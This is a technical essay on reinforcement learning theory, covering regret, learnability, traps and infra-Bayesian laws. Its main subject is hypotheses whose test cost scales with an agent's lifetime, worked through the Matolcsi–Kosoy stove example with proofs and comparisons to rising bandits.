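# Hypotheses that scale with an agent's lifetime, and the limits of testing them

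## An agent, its lifetime, and a claim that takes half of it to test

Learning theory studies how an agent can learn to act well in an unfamiliar environment. The agent has to try actions to find out what they do, which uses turns it could have given to the best action it already knows. Most claims about the world become easier to test as the agent's life gets longer, because the test takes a fixed number of turns and the agent benefits from the result for the rest of its life. But some claims take a fixed share of the agent's life to test. The standard example is the claim that a stove burns whoever touches it for half a lifetime and afterwards turns things to gold. It comes from a discussion of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents much smaller than the world they live in. Stating it precisely takes a few definitions.

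### Policies, environments and lifetimes

On each turn, an agent picks an action from a finite set and then receives an observation. A history is the record of all past actions and observations. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history (or a probability for each action, if the agent randomises). An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each observation for every history and action. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) illustrates both with a bird that has three levers. Each lever has a fixed probability, unknown to the bird, of releasing seeds when the bird steps on it, and otherwise does nothing. Those probabilities make up the environment. Any method, good or bad, that the bird uses to choose levers based on past results is a policy.

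Each turn t brings a loss ℓ(t) between 0 and 1, for instance 0 for seeds and 1 for no seeds. If the agent's life has no fixed end, there are infinitely many losses to add up, and the usual device is a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each later turn counts less than the one before. The total loss is

L = (1−γ) Σ γ^t ℓ(t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1−γ keeps L between 0 and 1, so L can be read as an average loss per turn. An agent that loses 1 on every turn forever has L = 1. Rewards, which are losses with the sign reversed, would work equally well.

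The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so an agent with discount factor γ cares about the future roughly as much as an agent with 1/(1−γ) equally important turns. We call that number its *lifetime*, which is 1,000 turns for γ = 0.999 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999. The match is loose, because the turns beyond the lifetime still carry about 37% of the total weight. If the agent instead has a fixed number of turns, T, its lifetime is T. Learning theorists let γ approach 1 to give the agent more and more time.

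### What an agent can learn

Loss is a poor measure of learning because every policy does badly in some environments. Learning theorists therefore use *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does in an environment than the best policy for that environment. A bird with three empty feeders has high loss but zero regret, because no policy could have found it food.

A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ goes to 1. Each environment stays fixed as the agent's lifetime grows, though the policy may change with γ.

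Suppose a bird has two levers and knows that one gives a seed 80% of the time and the other 50%, but not which is which. The two possibilities form a class of two environments. If the bird steps on each lever 100 times and then stays with whichever gave more seeds, it loses 30 seeds on average during the trial, because each of the 100 steps on the worse lever loses 0.3 seeds. The chance that it then stays with the worse lever is below one in 8,000. The 30 lost seeds come to a regret of 0.03 per turn in a life of 1,000 turns, and 0.00003 in a life of a million. If the bird also lengthens the trial as its lifetime grows, say in proportion to the square root of the lifetime, the chance of a mistake goes to zero as well, and so does the regret per turn in both environments.

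Environments like this one, where the observation depends only on the current action, are called bandits, after slot machines. David Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, gives a general argument that classes of bandits are learnable. The argument uses a policy that plays whichever action has had the lowest average loss so far, and tries the others at a rate that falls towards zero. Some much richer classes are also learnable, such as environments with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Matolcsi's rule of thumb is that a class will be learnable if no short mistake causes too much loss in any of its environments.

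A pair of environments that dates back to Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) breaks that rule as badly as possible. In both, the agent's first action sends it permanently to heaven, where it never loses anything, or to hell, where it loses 1 on every turn. Going left leads to heaven in the first environment and to hell in the second, and going right does the opposite. The agent has no evidence about which environment it is in before it acts, and finding out afterwards doesn't help because it can't leave. If it goes left with probability p, its regret is 1−p in the first environment and p in the second, so its regret is at least 1/2 in one of them, whatever γ is.

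The wrong first move is a *trap*, an action whose bad consequences the agent can never undo. A *prior*, meaning the probabilities an agent gives its hypotheses before it has any evidence, determines which way the agent should go but does not make the pair learnable. If the agent gives probability 0.6 to the environment where right leads to heaven, it should go right, but its expected regret is still 0.4 however long it lives. Matolcsi proves more generally that if a prior gives nonzero probability to every hypothesis in a countable class, then average regret under the prior goes to zero exactly when regret goes to zero on each hypothesis separately.

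Most learning theory sets traps aside. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) observes that nearly all work on sequential decisions assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from any error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points to a less obvious way to avoid the problem, which is to measure regret only from the agent's current state. An agent in hell then has zero regret, because all its actions are equally bad. The definition above measures regret from the first turn, so it includes the full loss from entering hell.

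### Laws and the worst case

All this assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. This is a demanding assumption for an agent in the physical world, which would need a complete model of something far larger than itself that also contains it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to avoid this assumption. Its hypotheses, called *laws*, constrain some features of the environment and leave the rest open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but for the people around it, the robot can at best name a range of possible behaviour. Formally, a law gives a convex set of probability distributions over observations (any mixture of two members is also a member), whereas an ordinary hypothesis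 gives just one distribution.

The agent then plans for the worst case that the law allows. Writers on the subject describe this as a game against a malevolent deity called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and chooses whatever the law permits to make its lifetime loss as large as possible. Regret with respect to a law is the gap between what a policy loses against Murphy and what the best policy for that law would lose. The definition of learnability stays the same, with laws in place of environments, and a good deal turns out to be learnable. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a polynomial-time learner for one family of laws. Its total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so its regret per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical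 RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first small agent of this kind, which had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with this kind of open-ended uncertainty.

These guarantees cover an agent's total score, not its success on any particular prediction. Matolcsi's shorter post *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (2023) describes an agent that predicts a string of 0s and 1s in which every fourth digit is 0. Suppose that one of the agent's laws captures this pattern and leaves the other digits to Murphy. A policy that guesses 0 on every fourth digit and tosses a coin on the others gets five digits in eight right on average, whatever Murphy does. Any policy with low regret on this law must therefore score about as well, but it may do so by getting other digits right while still missing the fourth ones. Matolcsi was only moderately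 satisfied with that. Kosoy thought it no great loss, because what matters to Kosoy is how well the agent does overall.

### Where the stove comes from

The stove example shows the same gap. According to Matolcsi, the original hope was that an agent could learn one simple regularity, such as that a hot stove burns the hand, and act on it without understanding the rest of the world. In the post's example, an agent has learned only this and expects the worst of everything else. Rain and a stubbed toe don't surprise it. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin. Its laws cannot account for so much good luck and it has no plan for the situation, so it may as well touch the stove.

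Made-up numbers show why the theory permits this. Suppose that each turn a burn causes a loss of 1, and the law allows everything else to cause a loss of up to 10. The best policy for the law avoids the stove and guarantees a loss of at most 10. If everything else causes a loss of only 6, an agent that touches the stove every turn loses 7, which a regret bound allows because it is less than 10. The objection that Murphy would exploit this policy fails, because Murphy would have to give up 4 to inflict 1. Matolcsi admits that the story is a little unfair, because the problem disappears if the agent has a law that accounts for most of its luck.

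One repair would be to keep the law that the stove burns whenever the agent touches it, and add that everything else causes the agent an average loss of at most c per turn. With laws like this for many values of c, mild weather would no longer confuse the agent. In the numbers above, a loss of 7 would count as regret under the law with c = 6.

The difficulty is defining "on average". Matolcsi saw only two ways to do it, and both have problems. The first is to fix a window and require, say, at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns. But the good and bad runs in the agent's environment may get longer and longer, and then every law with a fixed window eventually fails. The second is to take a discounted average over the agent's whole life. Then γ has to appear in the law, which the definition of learnability rules out because the hypothesis must stay fixed while γ goes to 1.

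The post considers what would go wrong if laws could contain γ. Its example is a law under which the stove burns at most 1/(2(1−γ)) times, then turns things to gold. That is up to 500 burns at γ = 0.999 and up to 5,000 at γ = 0.9999, which is half the agent's lifetime in both cases. An agent that plans for the worst has to expect the maximum, since Murphy will use every burn the law permits. It can therefore test the claim only by touching a hot stove for half its life. If the claim is false, the agent gets all those burns and no gold, but if the claim is true, an agent that never tests it misses the gold. If the limit were a fixed 10,000 burns instead, the test would take up a smaller share of the agent's life as lifetimes grew, about 1% for an agent with a million turns.

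A *horizon-scaled claim* is a hypothesis whose content changes with the agent's lifetime, like the stove law. Such a claim doesn't have to involve a trap. The agent can walk away from the stove after any touch, with no harm beyond the burns it already has.

### Kosoy's reply

In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Kosoy argued that the agent that goes back to the stove after a lucky day is exploring. It is checking hypotheses under which touching the stove is sometimes good, and it has to check them to learn any class that contains them. The behaviour looks wrong only because the example is a stove. People who played with chemicals may once have looked just as foolish, but what they did led to chemistry. Kosoy's reply is about the stove example, but it also bears on the law with γ in it.

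Matolcsi still thought the problem was real, though perhaps unavoidable. The agent in the story has already explored and has burned its hand many times. That would normally be enough to guarantee that it stays away, but a change in the weather removes the guarantee. This does seem odder than the occasional burn that any agent has to accept while exploring.

Kosoy granted that a regret bound alone does not rule out touching the stove again, but doubted that a natural algorithm would do it. Kosoy described algorithms modeled on UCB (upper confidence bound) as occasionally picking a hypothesis that still fits the evidence and following the best policy for it. Such an algorithm would touch the stove again only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile, assuming the policy it follows is sensible.

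To exclude the senseless touch altogether, Kosoy tried a stricter standard, which required the agent to converge to a policy that is optimal for the true law even with a little noise added. Kosoy then withdrew it, because two laws can be true of the same world, one more detailed than the other, and in general no policy is optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that there may be "no such thing" as having learned that the stove always burns. Given a rich enough prior, there is always some way in which touching it might do good, so the agent must keep exploring. The exception is an agent that has a perfect model of its environment and so is never pleasantly surprised.

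Matolcsi seems to be right about the bound, and Kosoy's point about algorithms is plausible too, but the stove that turns things to gold is a harder case than the one they were arguing over. If hypotheses can depend on γ, a prior rich enough to include a reason for every touch will also include hypotheses on which the benefit arrives only after half a lifetime of touching. The appeal to exploration justifies a few touches, because they barely reduce a long-lived agent's total reward, but a few touches are not enough to test such a hypothesis.

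### The running example

The arithmetic is simple if the agent's life has a fixed end. The agent has T turns, all of equal weight, and T is even. On each turn it either touches the stove or leaves it alone. Leaving it alone gives a reward of 0. If the claim is false, every touch gives a reward of −1. If the claim is true, the first T/2 touches each give −1 and every later touch gives G, where G is greater than 1.

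When the claim is true, the best policy is to touch the stove on every turn. This yields −T/2 in the first half and +GT/2 in the second, a total of (G−1)T/2. G must therefore be above 1, or the gold would not make up for the burns even if the agent knew it was coming. (With discounting and a lifetime of 1/(1−γ), the first half-lifetime holds only about 39% of the weight, so G would need to be above roughly 0.65.) When the claim is false, the best policy is never to touch the stove, which yields 0.

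With T = 1,000 and G = 3, three simple policies come out as follows.

| Policy | Total reward if the claim is true | Total reward if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Never touch | 0 | 0 |
| Touch 100 times, then stop | −100 | −100 |
| Touch until the answer is clear, then do what is best | +1,000 | −501 |

The *test cost* is the reward an agent gives up to find out whether a claim is true. If the claim is false, the test cost here is 501, or T/2 + 1 in general, because touch 501 is the first whose result depends on whether the claim is true. An agent that stops after 100 touches has done a fifth of the test and learned nothing about the claim. The proof that no policy can learn such a claim relies on the fact that the stove burns the same way through touch 500 whether the claim is true or false.

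## How to tell whether a claim scales with the lifetime

The stove test requires 501 burns in a life of 1,000 turns. Whether such a claim stays hard to test in longer lives depends on how the number of burns required grows with the lifetime.

### Dividing the test cost by the lifetime

To check a claim, we find the test that would settle it with the least loss of reward. We then calculate how much reward an agent with T turns gives up on that test if the claim is false, and divide by T. If the ratio goes to zero as T grows, a long-lived agent loses little reward per turn by running the test. If the ratio levels off above zero, the test takes a fixed share of the agent's life, however long it lives.

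For the stove, testing "gold after n touches" takes n + 1 burns, or 501 when n = 500. The table gives this number as a share of T. If the agent could watch someone else touch the stove, it might be able to test the claim without getting burned.

| Claim | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | As T grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold after 50 touches | 51% | 0.51% | 0.0051% | goes to 0 |
| Gold after √T touches | 11% | 1.01% | 0.10% | goes to 0 |
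| Gold after T/10 touches | 11% | 10.01% | 10.00% | stays near 10% |
| Gold after T/2 touches | 51% | 50.01% | 50.00% | stays near 50% |
| Never gold | 100% | 100% | 100% | stays at 100% |

A single lifetime is not enough to tell these claims apart. At T = 100, "gold after 50 touches" and "gold after T/2 touches" describe the same stove, and they differ only for agents with other lifetimes. The procedure therefore requires the number of touches before the gold to be written as a function of T.

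To confirm the claim in the last row, that the stove never turns anything to gold, an agent would have to touch the stove on every turn of its life. But no agent needs to do this, because if the claim is true, the best policy is to leave the stove alone, and the agent can do that without confirming the claim.

So a high ratio is a problem only if the agent also loses a lot of reward by ignoring the claim. The second quantity to calculate is therefore the reward the agent misses if the claim is true and it never runs the test. For gold after T/2 touches, this is (G−1)T/2, which at G = 3 equals T, or an average of 1 per turn. If G were only 1 + 2/√T, the agent would miss just √T in total, so it could safely ignore the claim even though the test would still take half its life.

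### Claims that mention the lifetime and cost little

"Gold after √T touches" is a horizon-scaled claim because its content changes with T, but the ratio √T/T goes to zero as T grows. Matolcsi's rule that a hypothesis may not contain γ seems stricter than necessary, because it would exclude this claim along with the T/2 claim.

Kosoy's earlier formalism, in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, has no such rule. There a hypothesis may be a family of environments, one for each scale of the time discount, just as a learner may be a family of policies. The formalism allows this because an environment may contain other agents, whose horizons grow along with the learner's. The definition of learnability is otherwise the same.

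Under this definition, "gold after √T touches" and "never gold" together form a learnable class. The agent touches the stove √T + 1 times (rounding √T down) and continues only if it has seen gold. Its regret is zero if gold appears and about 1/√T per turn if it doesn't. Even "gold after T/2 touches" is learnable when it is the only hypothesis in the class, because the agent can follow the best policy for it. Adding "never gold" to that class creates the difficulty.

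Bandits are a well-known case in which dependence on the lifetime is harmless. Koehler (2026), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds*, states the standard result that, with K levers and T turns, every policy has a total expected regret of at least c√(KT) for some setting of the levers, where c is a constant. A common algorithm, UCB1, gets within a logarithmic factor of this bound. The settings used to prove the bound change with T. In the usual proof for two levers, their average payoffs differ by 1/(2√T), so the levers become more alike as the lifetime grows.

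Suppose a bird has 10,000 turns and knows that its first lever gives a seed 50.5% of the time. The second lever gives a seed either 50% or 51% of the time, and the bird doesn't know which. Even if it spent every turn on the second lever, it would have about a 16% chance of guessing the wrong rate. Over 10,000 turns, the observed share of seeds typically strays from the true rate by half a percentage point, which is the distance from either rate to the midpoint between them. With a million turns, the chance of a mistake is the same if the first lever's rate is 50.05% and the second's is either 50% or 50.1%.

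Measured in turns, this is harder to test than the stove, because even a whole lifetime doesn't reliably settle which lever is better. But when T is 10,000, each step on the wrong lever loses only 0.005 seeds on average, so the bird can't lose more than 50 seeds in its life. With a million turns it can't lose more than 500, or 0.05% of T. Test cost counts reward rather than turns because the bird may die without knowing which lever was better and still have lost very little. With a horizon-scaled stove, each burn loses as much reward in a long life as in a short one.

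### Lost time is not a trap

The ratio is also high for traps. In Hutter's heaven-and-hell pair, a single action shows which environment the agent is in, but the wrong action loses it T in reward. This case differs from the stove in how much reward the agent can still get after the test.

An agent in hell can get nothing. An agent that has burned itself 501 times on an ordinary stove can still receive 0 on each of its remaining 499 turns, as much as if it had never touched the stove.

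A rule against irreversible actions would keep an agent out of hell (at least if it could recognise the danger), but would not keep it away from the stove, because no single touch is irreversible or causes more than one burn. But an agent can stop partway through the stove test, so its designer can cap the loss in advance, which isn't possible with heaven and hell.

Waiting also reduces what the agent can gain. Take the stove with T = 1,000 and G = 3, and suppose it does produce gold after 500 touches. An agent that leaves it alone for s turns and then touches it on every remaining turn ends up with 1,000 − 3s, provided it reaches the gold. After 334 idle turns, the gold can no longer make up for the burns, because the agent has too few turns left, even though the stove hasn't changed.

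### A class that hides the problem

Suppose a designer follows Matolcsi's rule and allows only hypotheses with fixed numbers in them. The class contains "gold after n touches" for every positive integer n, plus "never gold". (A skill that becomes useful after an unknown amount of practice would give a similar class.) No hypothesis in the class contains T or γ. Each "gold after n touches" claim has a fixed test cost of n + 1, so it passes the ratio test.

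The class is also learnable. Matolcsi and *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* both prove that a countable class, meaning one whose members can be listed as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, is learnable if every finite subset of it is. Here, every finite subset is learnable because it has a largest n, say N, and an agent with a long enough life can make N + 1 touches without losing much overall.

The proof combines the policies for finite subsets into one family. For each k, some family of policies learns the first k hypotheses on the list, so there is a lifetime T_k beyond which that family's regret is below 1/k on all k of them. We can choose these thresholds so that they increase without limit. An agent whose lifetime lies between T_k and T_{k+1} uses the policy from family k. Its regret on the seventh hypothesis, for example, is below 1/7 once the lifetime passes T₇, below 1/8 once it passes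 T₈, and so on towards zero. The same argument works for every hypothesis on the list.

The proof uses finite subsets because a single lifetime threshold has to work for every hypothesis in the subset. Each hypothesis has its own threshold, and in a finite subset the largest of these works for all of them. In an infinite class, the thresholds may grow without bound, in which case no single threshold works for every hypothesis.

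In the stove example, the agent can also learn the class directly with a simple policy. It touches the stove √T + 1 times and keeps touching it only if it has seen gold. The next table gives this policy's regret per turn when G = 3.

| True hypothesis | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gold | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Gold after 50 touches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gold after 5,000 touches | 1.01 | 2.98 | 0 |
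| The worst hypothesis for that T | 2.97 | 2.997 | 2.9997 |

For each fixed hypothesis, the regret eventually goes to zero, as the theorem requires. But for "gold after 5,000 touches", the regret first rises, because a longer life contains more gold for the agent to miss. It drops to zero only at a lifetime of 25 million turns, when the trial becomes long enough to reach the gold.

The last row never improves as the lifetime grows, because there is always some n just beyond the end of the trial, and an agent in that world gives up one touch before the gold begins. A longer trial would move this n further out but would increase regret if there were no gold. No choice of trial length solves the problem, because the class always contains a hypothesis with n near T/2, and no policy can have low regret on both that hypothesis and "never gold".

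Removing γ from the hypotheses therefore doesn't exclude the stove that takes half a lifetime to test. For an agent with 10,000 turns, a stove that turns things to gold after 5,000 touches is the same stove as one that does so after T/2 touches. Matolcsi's rule is too strict because it excludes the harmless √T claim, and too lenient because it admits a class that contains, at every lifetime, the environment it was meant to exclude. The rule does preserve learnability in Matolcsi's sense, but that guarantee is weaker than it looks.

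### Which comes first, the world or the lifetime

The two kinds of guarantee differ in the order of their quantifiers. Let R(T, h) be the regret per turn of an agent with lifetime T when hypothesis h is true. Learnability requires that

for every h, R(T, h) → 0 as T → ∞.

The stronger guarantee is that

the largest value of R(T, h) over all h in the class → 0 as T → ∞.

(If there is no largest value, use the least upper bound.) Under the first guarantee, we fix the world and then let the lifetime grow. Under the second, we fix the lifetime and then find the worst world for that lifetime. The gold class satisfies only the first guarantee. Bandits satisfy the second, since UCB1's worst regret per turn goes to zero even though the hardest setting changes with T.

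The same distinction appears in the theory of learning from examples, where a learner sees n labelled cases and tries to label new ones correctly. The classical standard, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, bounds the error on the worst data source for each n. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that this is too pessimistic, because the worst source can change with n. In practice the source usually stays the same while the learner collects more data. They instead study "universal" learning, in which the error must go to zero on every source, but the speed may depend on the source.

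It matters whether the rules are fixed before or after the number of examples is known. Suppose a learner has ten candidate rules, one of them correct, and picks any rule that fits all the examples so far. If each wrong rule fails on at least 10% of cases, the chance that any of them survives 100 examples is below 0.03%. But an opponent who knows there will be 100 examples can choose a wrong rule that fails on only 0.1% of cases, which has a 90% chance of surviving. The chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of examples for any fixed set of rules, but an opponent who knows that number in advance can always find a wrong rule that is hard to rule out.

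That opponent does little damage, since a rule that fails on 0.1% of cases is nearly correct. In the two-lever bandit, too, the worst case is hard to identify, but getting it wrong does little harm. In other problems, the worst-case loss stays large. Bousquet and colleagues show that a class can be universally learnable at an exponential rate and yet not PAC learnable. Similarly, the √T trial learns each member of the gold class, and its regret on "never gold" falls like 1/√T, but its worst regret stays near 3.

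They also prove that, apart from trivial cases, universal learning has only three possible rates: exponential, proportional to 1/n, and arbitrarily slow. In the slow case the learner eventually succeeds on every source, but no single rate holds for all of them. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) extends the theory to data that no rule in the class fits perfectly, and finds four cases instead of three. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with $Q$-Aggregation* (2026) examines whether universal and uniform guarantees are compatible when both are achievable. The gold class does not allow both, so a designer has to decide how useful the weaker one is.

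It makes sense to fix the world first, because the physics of a stove presumably doesn't depend on how long the agent will live. An agent can build this into its prior. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to "never gold" and spreads the other half over the values of n so that, if there is gold, the chance that it takes N or more touches is 1/N. The √T trial then has an expected regret of about 0.02 per turn at T = 10,000 and 0.002 at T = 1,000,000. The values of n that cause high regret still exist, but they become less likely as the lifetime grows.

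The argument against it is that an agent has only one lifetime. A guarantee that regret will eventually vanish is of little use to an agent with 10,000 turns if the gold takes 5,000 touches to appear. And sometimes a claim is chosen after the lifetime is known. Someone who wants the agent to keep touching the stove could find out T and then claim that the gold begins after T/2 touches. If the agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to that claim and 1/2 to "never gold" at every lifetime, the expected regret of the √T trial stays at about 0.5 per turn.

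## Showing that no policy can learn such a claim

The √T trial isn't the best policy for that prior. An agent that always runs the full test has an expected regret of about 0.25 per turn, instead of 0.5. No policy can bring the regret down to zero, and proving this takes only a little arithmetic.

### Two worlds with the same burns

We return to the stove with T turns. We call the world where the claim is true the gold world, and the world where it is false the ordinary world. As before, a burn gives −1, a touch that produces gold gives G, and an idle turn gives 0.

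Suppose we run an arbitrary policy in both worlds, with the same coin tosses if it randomises. The first action is the same in both because the agent has seen nothing yet. The observation that follows is also the same, so the second action is too. The histories and actions continue to match in this way up to touch T/2 + 1.

More computing power doesn't help, because computation only turns a history into an action. A better way of updating beliefs doesn't help either. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under each, and each burn has probability 1 in both worlds. If T is 10,000, an agent that starts by giving the claim a probability of 10% still gives it 10% after 5,000 burns. The proof assumes that touching the stove is the only source of evidence.

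Let q be the probability that the agent completes the test in the ordinary world, meaning that it makes touch T/2 + 1 during its life. Since the histories in the two worlds match until then, q is the same in the gold world.

- In the ordinary world, the best policy gets 0. With probability q the agent burns itself more than T/2 times, so its regret is at least qT/2.
- In the gold world, the best policy gets (G−1)T/2. With probability 1−q the agent never sees gold and ends up with 0 at most, so its regret is at least (1−q)(G−1)T/2.

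Raising q increases the bound in the ordinary world and lowers it in the gold world. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal:

qT/2 = (1−q)(G−1)T/2, which gives q = (G−1)/G.

Both bounds then equal (G−1)T/(2G), and every policy has at least this much regret in one of the two worlds.

With G = 3 and T = 10,000, q is 2/3 and the bound is 3,333. An agent can get within one burn of the bound by rolling a die at the start of its life, then running the full test if it rolls 1 to 4 and never touching the stove if it rolls 5 or 6. Its expected regret is 3,334 in the ordinary world (two thirds of 5,001 burns) and 3,333 in the gold world (a one-third chance of missing 10,000). Without the die, the worst-case regret is 5,001 for an agent that always tests and 10,000 for one that never does.

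Per turn, the bound is (G−1)/(2G), which doesn't depend on T. For G = 3 it is 1/3, whether the agent lives for a thousand turns or a billion. Learning the pair would require the regret per turn to go to zero in both worlds, so no family of policies learns it, or any larger class that contains it. (For the class with a fixed number in each hypothesis, the proof rules out only the guarantee that holds uniformly over the class.)

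| G | Chance of testing that minimises worst-case regret | Worst-case regret per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.045 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 11 | 91% | 0.45 |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.4995 |

The last row shows a weakness of using worst-case regret to guide action. An agent that minimises worst-case regret considers the size of a reward but not its likelihood, so anyone could get the agent to burn itself for half its life by describing a large enough reward of gold. A prior would let the agent weigh the likelihood, but the agent would still have to risk regret in one world or the other.

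Nothing here depends on the share being exactly half. If the burns take up a share f of the lifetime, and the gold is still worth them, the same steps give a worst-case regret per turn of

f − f²/(G(1−f)).

If the claim is that gold comes after T/10 touches, and G = 3, the regret is 0.096 for every lifetime T. If the claim is that gold comes after √T touches, f is 1/√T, and the regret goes to zero as T grows.

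### The same proof with discounting

Under discounting, the burns fill the first half-lifetime, which carries about 39% of the total weight (1 − e^(−1/2) as γ approaches 1), so "half its life" only loosely describes what the agent gives up. The burns would have to last about 0.69 lifetimes, or 693 turns at γ = 0.999, to use up half of the weight.

Discounting doesn't offer a way out either. Putting the test off makes the burns count for less, but it also delays the gold, which loses value in the same proportion. If the agent waits s turns and then touches the stove on every turn, both the loss in the ordinary world and the net gain in the gold world shrink by the factor γ^s. Waiting until this factor has fallen to 0.78, which takes about a quarter of a lifetime, gives the same expected regret as starting at once with probability 0.78. Pausing between touches makes things worse, because for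 the gold to arrive at a given time, some of the burns must then come earlier.

So the proof still works if q is the average of this factor over the policy's coin tosses, with the factor set to 0 whenever the agent never completes the test. If the agent pauses along the way, s is the total delay in reaching the gold. With G = 3, the full test loses an average of 0.39 per turn in the ordinary world. The best policy in the gold world gains 3 × 0.61 − 0.39, or about 1.43. The regret is at least 0.39q in the ordinary world and at least 1.43(1−q) in the gold world. These bounds are equal at q ≈ 0.78, where both are about 0.31.

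This number hardly changes with the lifetime. It is 0.315 at γ = 0.9, 0.309 at γ = 0.99, and 0.308 from γ = 0.999 onwards. If the burns lasted 0.69 lifetimes, and so carried exactly half the weight, the worst-case regret would be 1/3, as it was with a fixed end.

### Levers that improve with use

Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Rising Rested Bandits*, prove a similar result for levers whose payoff depends on how often the agent has pulled them. One of their motivating examples is choosing which of several learning algorithms to train, when each improves only while it is training. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and never fall. If a payoff can jump by as much as 1 between pulls, then for every policy there is a problem with two such levers on which its regret is at least T/12. The stove is a lever of this kind. If we rescale its rewards so that a burn is worth 0 and gold is worth 1, the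 worst-case regret of T/3 for G = 3 also becomes T/12.

A natural repair is to assume that improvement never speeds up. Under this assumption, called concavity, a lever that has stopped improving can never start again, so two equal burns in a row would prove that the stove will never give gold. The algorithm that Fiandri and colleagues propose relies on this assumption. In the version without noise, it estimates the reward each lever would give by now if the agent had pulled it on every turn so far and the reward had kept rising at its latest rate. It then pulls the lever with the highest estimate. It would stop touching the stove after two burns, which is right in the ordinary world but wrong in the gold world.

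But Fiandri and colleagues also show that concavity is not enough to make the problem learnable. In their example, one lever always gives a reward of about 0.44. The other gives n/T on its nth pull, and either keeps rising until the end of the agent's life or levels off at 1/2 after T/2 pulls. Over a whole life, the second lever averages about 0.5 if it keeps rising and 0.375 if it levels off, so choosing the wrong lever loses about 1/16 per turn in either case. The agent can't tell the cases apart during the first T/2 turns, and whichever lever it pulls on each of those turns is wrong in one case. The regrets in the two cases therefore add up to at least T/32, so one of them is at least T/64.

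In this pair, the lever improves steadily, with no burns or sudden change, and the agent only needs to know whether the improvement will last. So a claim can be unlearnable in the same way as the one in the stove example, even when progress towards the reward is visible from the start.

The difficulty shrinks when the two cases separate earlier. If they can look alike for at most T^β pulls, with β below 1, the lower bound falls to T^β/32. Noisy rewards add a term that grows like T^(2/3). Both terms, divided by T, go to zero as T grows.

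*Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, compares improving levers with two kinds that agents can learn. One kind gets worse with use. Algorithms with vanishing regret per turn exist for such levers if the drop between consecutive pulls is bounded. A stove of this kind would give gold for the first T/2 touches and burn afterwards. This claim mentions half a lifetime, as the original does, but an agent can touch the stove until the first burn and then stop, so it is burned only once.

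The other kind changes with time, whether or not anyone pulls it. Such algorithms exist here too, given limits on how often or how much the payoffs change. Suppose the stove starts giving gold at turn T/2 regardless of how often the agent has touched it. An agent that checks it once every √T turns suffers at most about √T burns and misses at most about √T turns of gold. The original stove is hard because only the agent's own touches bring the gold closer, and the agent must endure all those burns before it knows whether there is any gold.

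### Why the positive theorems don't apply

Two known theorems may seem to conflict with this result. The first is that environments with finitely many hidden states are learnable if they are communicating, meaning the agent can always get from any state to any other. Kosoy proved the second, which extends this to laws with finitely many states, provided the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does.

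To compare the stove with these environments, let its state be the number of touches so far, up to T/2. The agent can never lower this number, so the stove as described is not communicating. Suppose instead that the stove cools down when left alone, so that one idle turn resets the count to zero. The stove is then communicating, because the agent can get from any state to any other. But the gold still takes T/2 touches, now in a row, and the two-world proof still works, so the claim is unlearnable even when the agent can always return to earlier states.

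A hypothesis that scales with the agent's lifetime violates the assumption that each hypothesis is one finite environment that stays the same as the lifetime grows. A stove that gives gold after 5,000 touches is an environment with 5,001 states, and an agent with a long enough life can learn it. "Gold after T/2 touches", where T is the agent's lifetime, describes a different environment for every T, with 501 states at T = 1,000 and 500,001 at T = 1,000,000.

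*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) shows how regret depends on the size of an environment when the agent can see the current state. The environment's *diameter*, D, is the expected number of turns the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. For the cooling stove in the gold world, D is T/2, because it takes T/2 touches to get from a cold stove to the gold.

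Their algorithm, UCRL2, considers all the environments that fit the evidence so far and follows a nearly optimal policy for the most favourable one. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, its total regret is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1−δ. When D and S are fixed, this grows only slightly faster than √T, so the regret per turn goes to zero. When both are about T/2, it grows faster than T². The table gives the bound per turn for the cooling stove with δ = 0.05. The regret per turn can't exceed 1 anyway, so any entry above 1 is empty.

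| Lifetime T | Gold after 50 touches | Gold after T/2 touches |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 4,300 | 4.2 × 10^7 |
| 10^8 | 57 | 5.6 × 10^13 |
| 10^12 | 0.68 | 6.7 × 10^19 |
| 10^14 | 0.07 | 7.1 × 10^22 |

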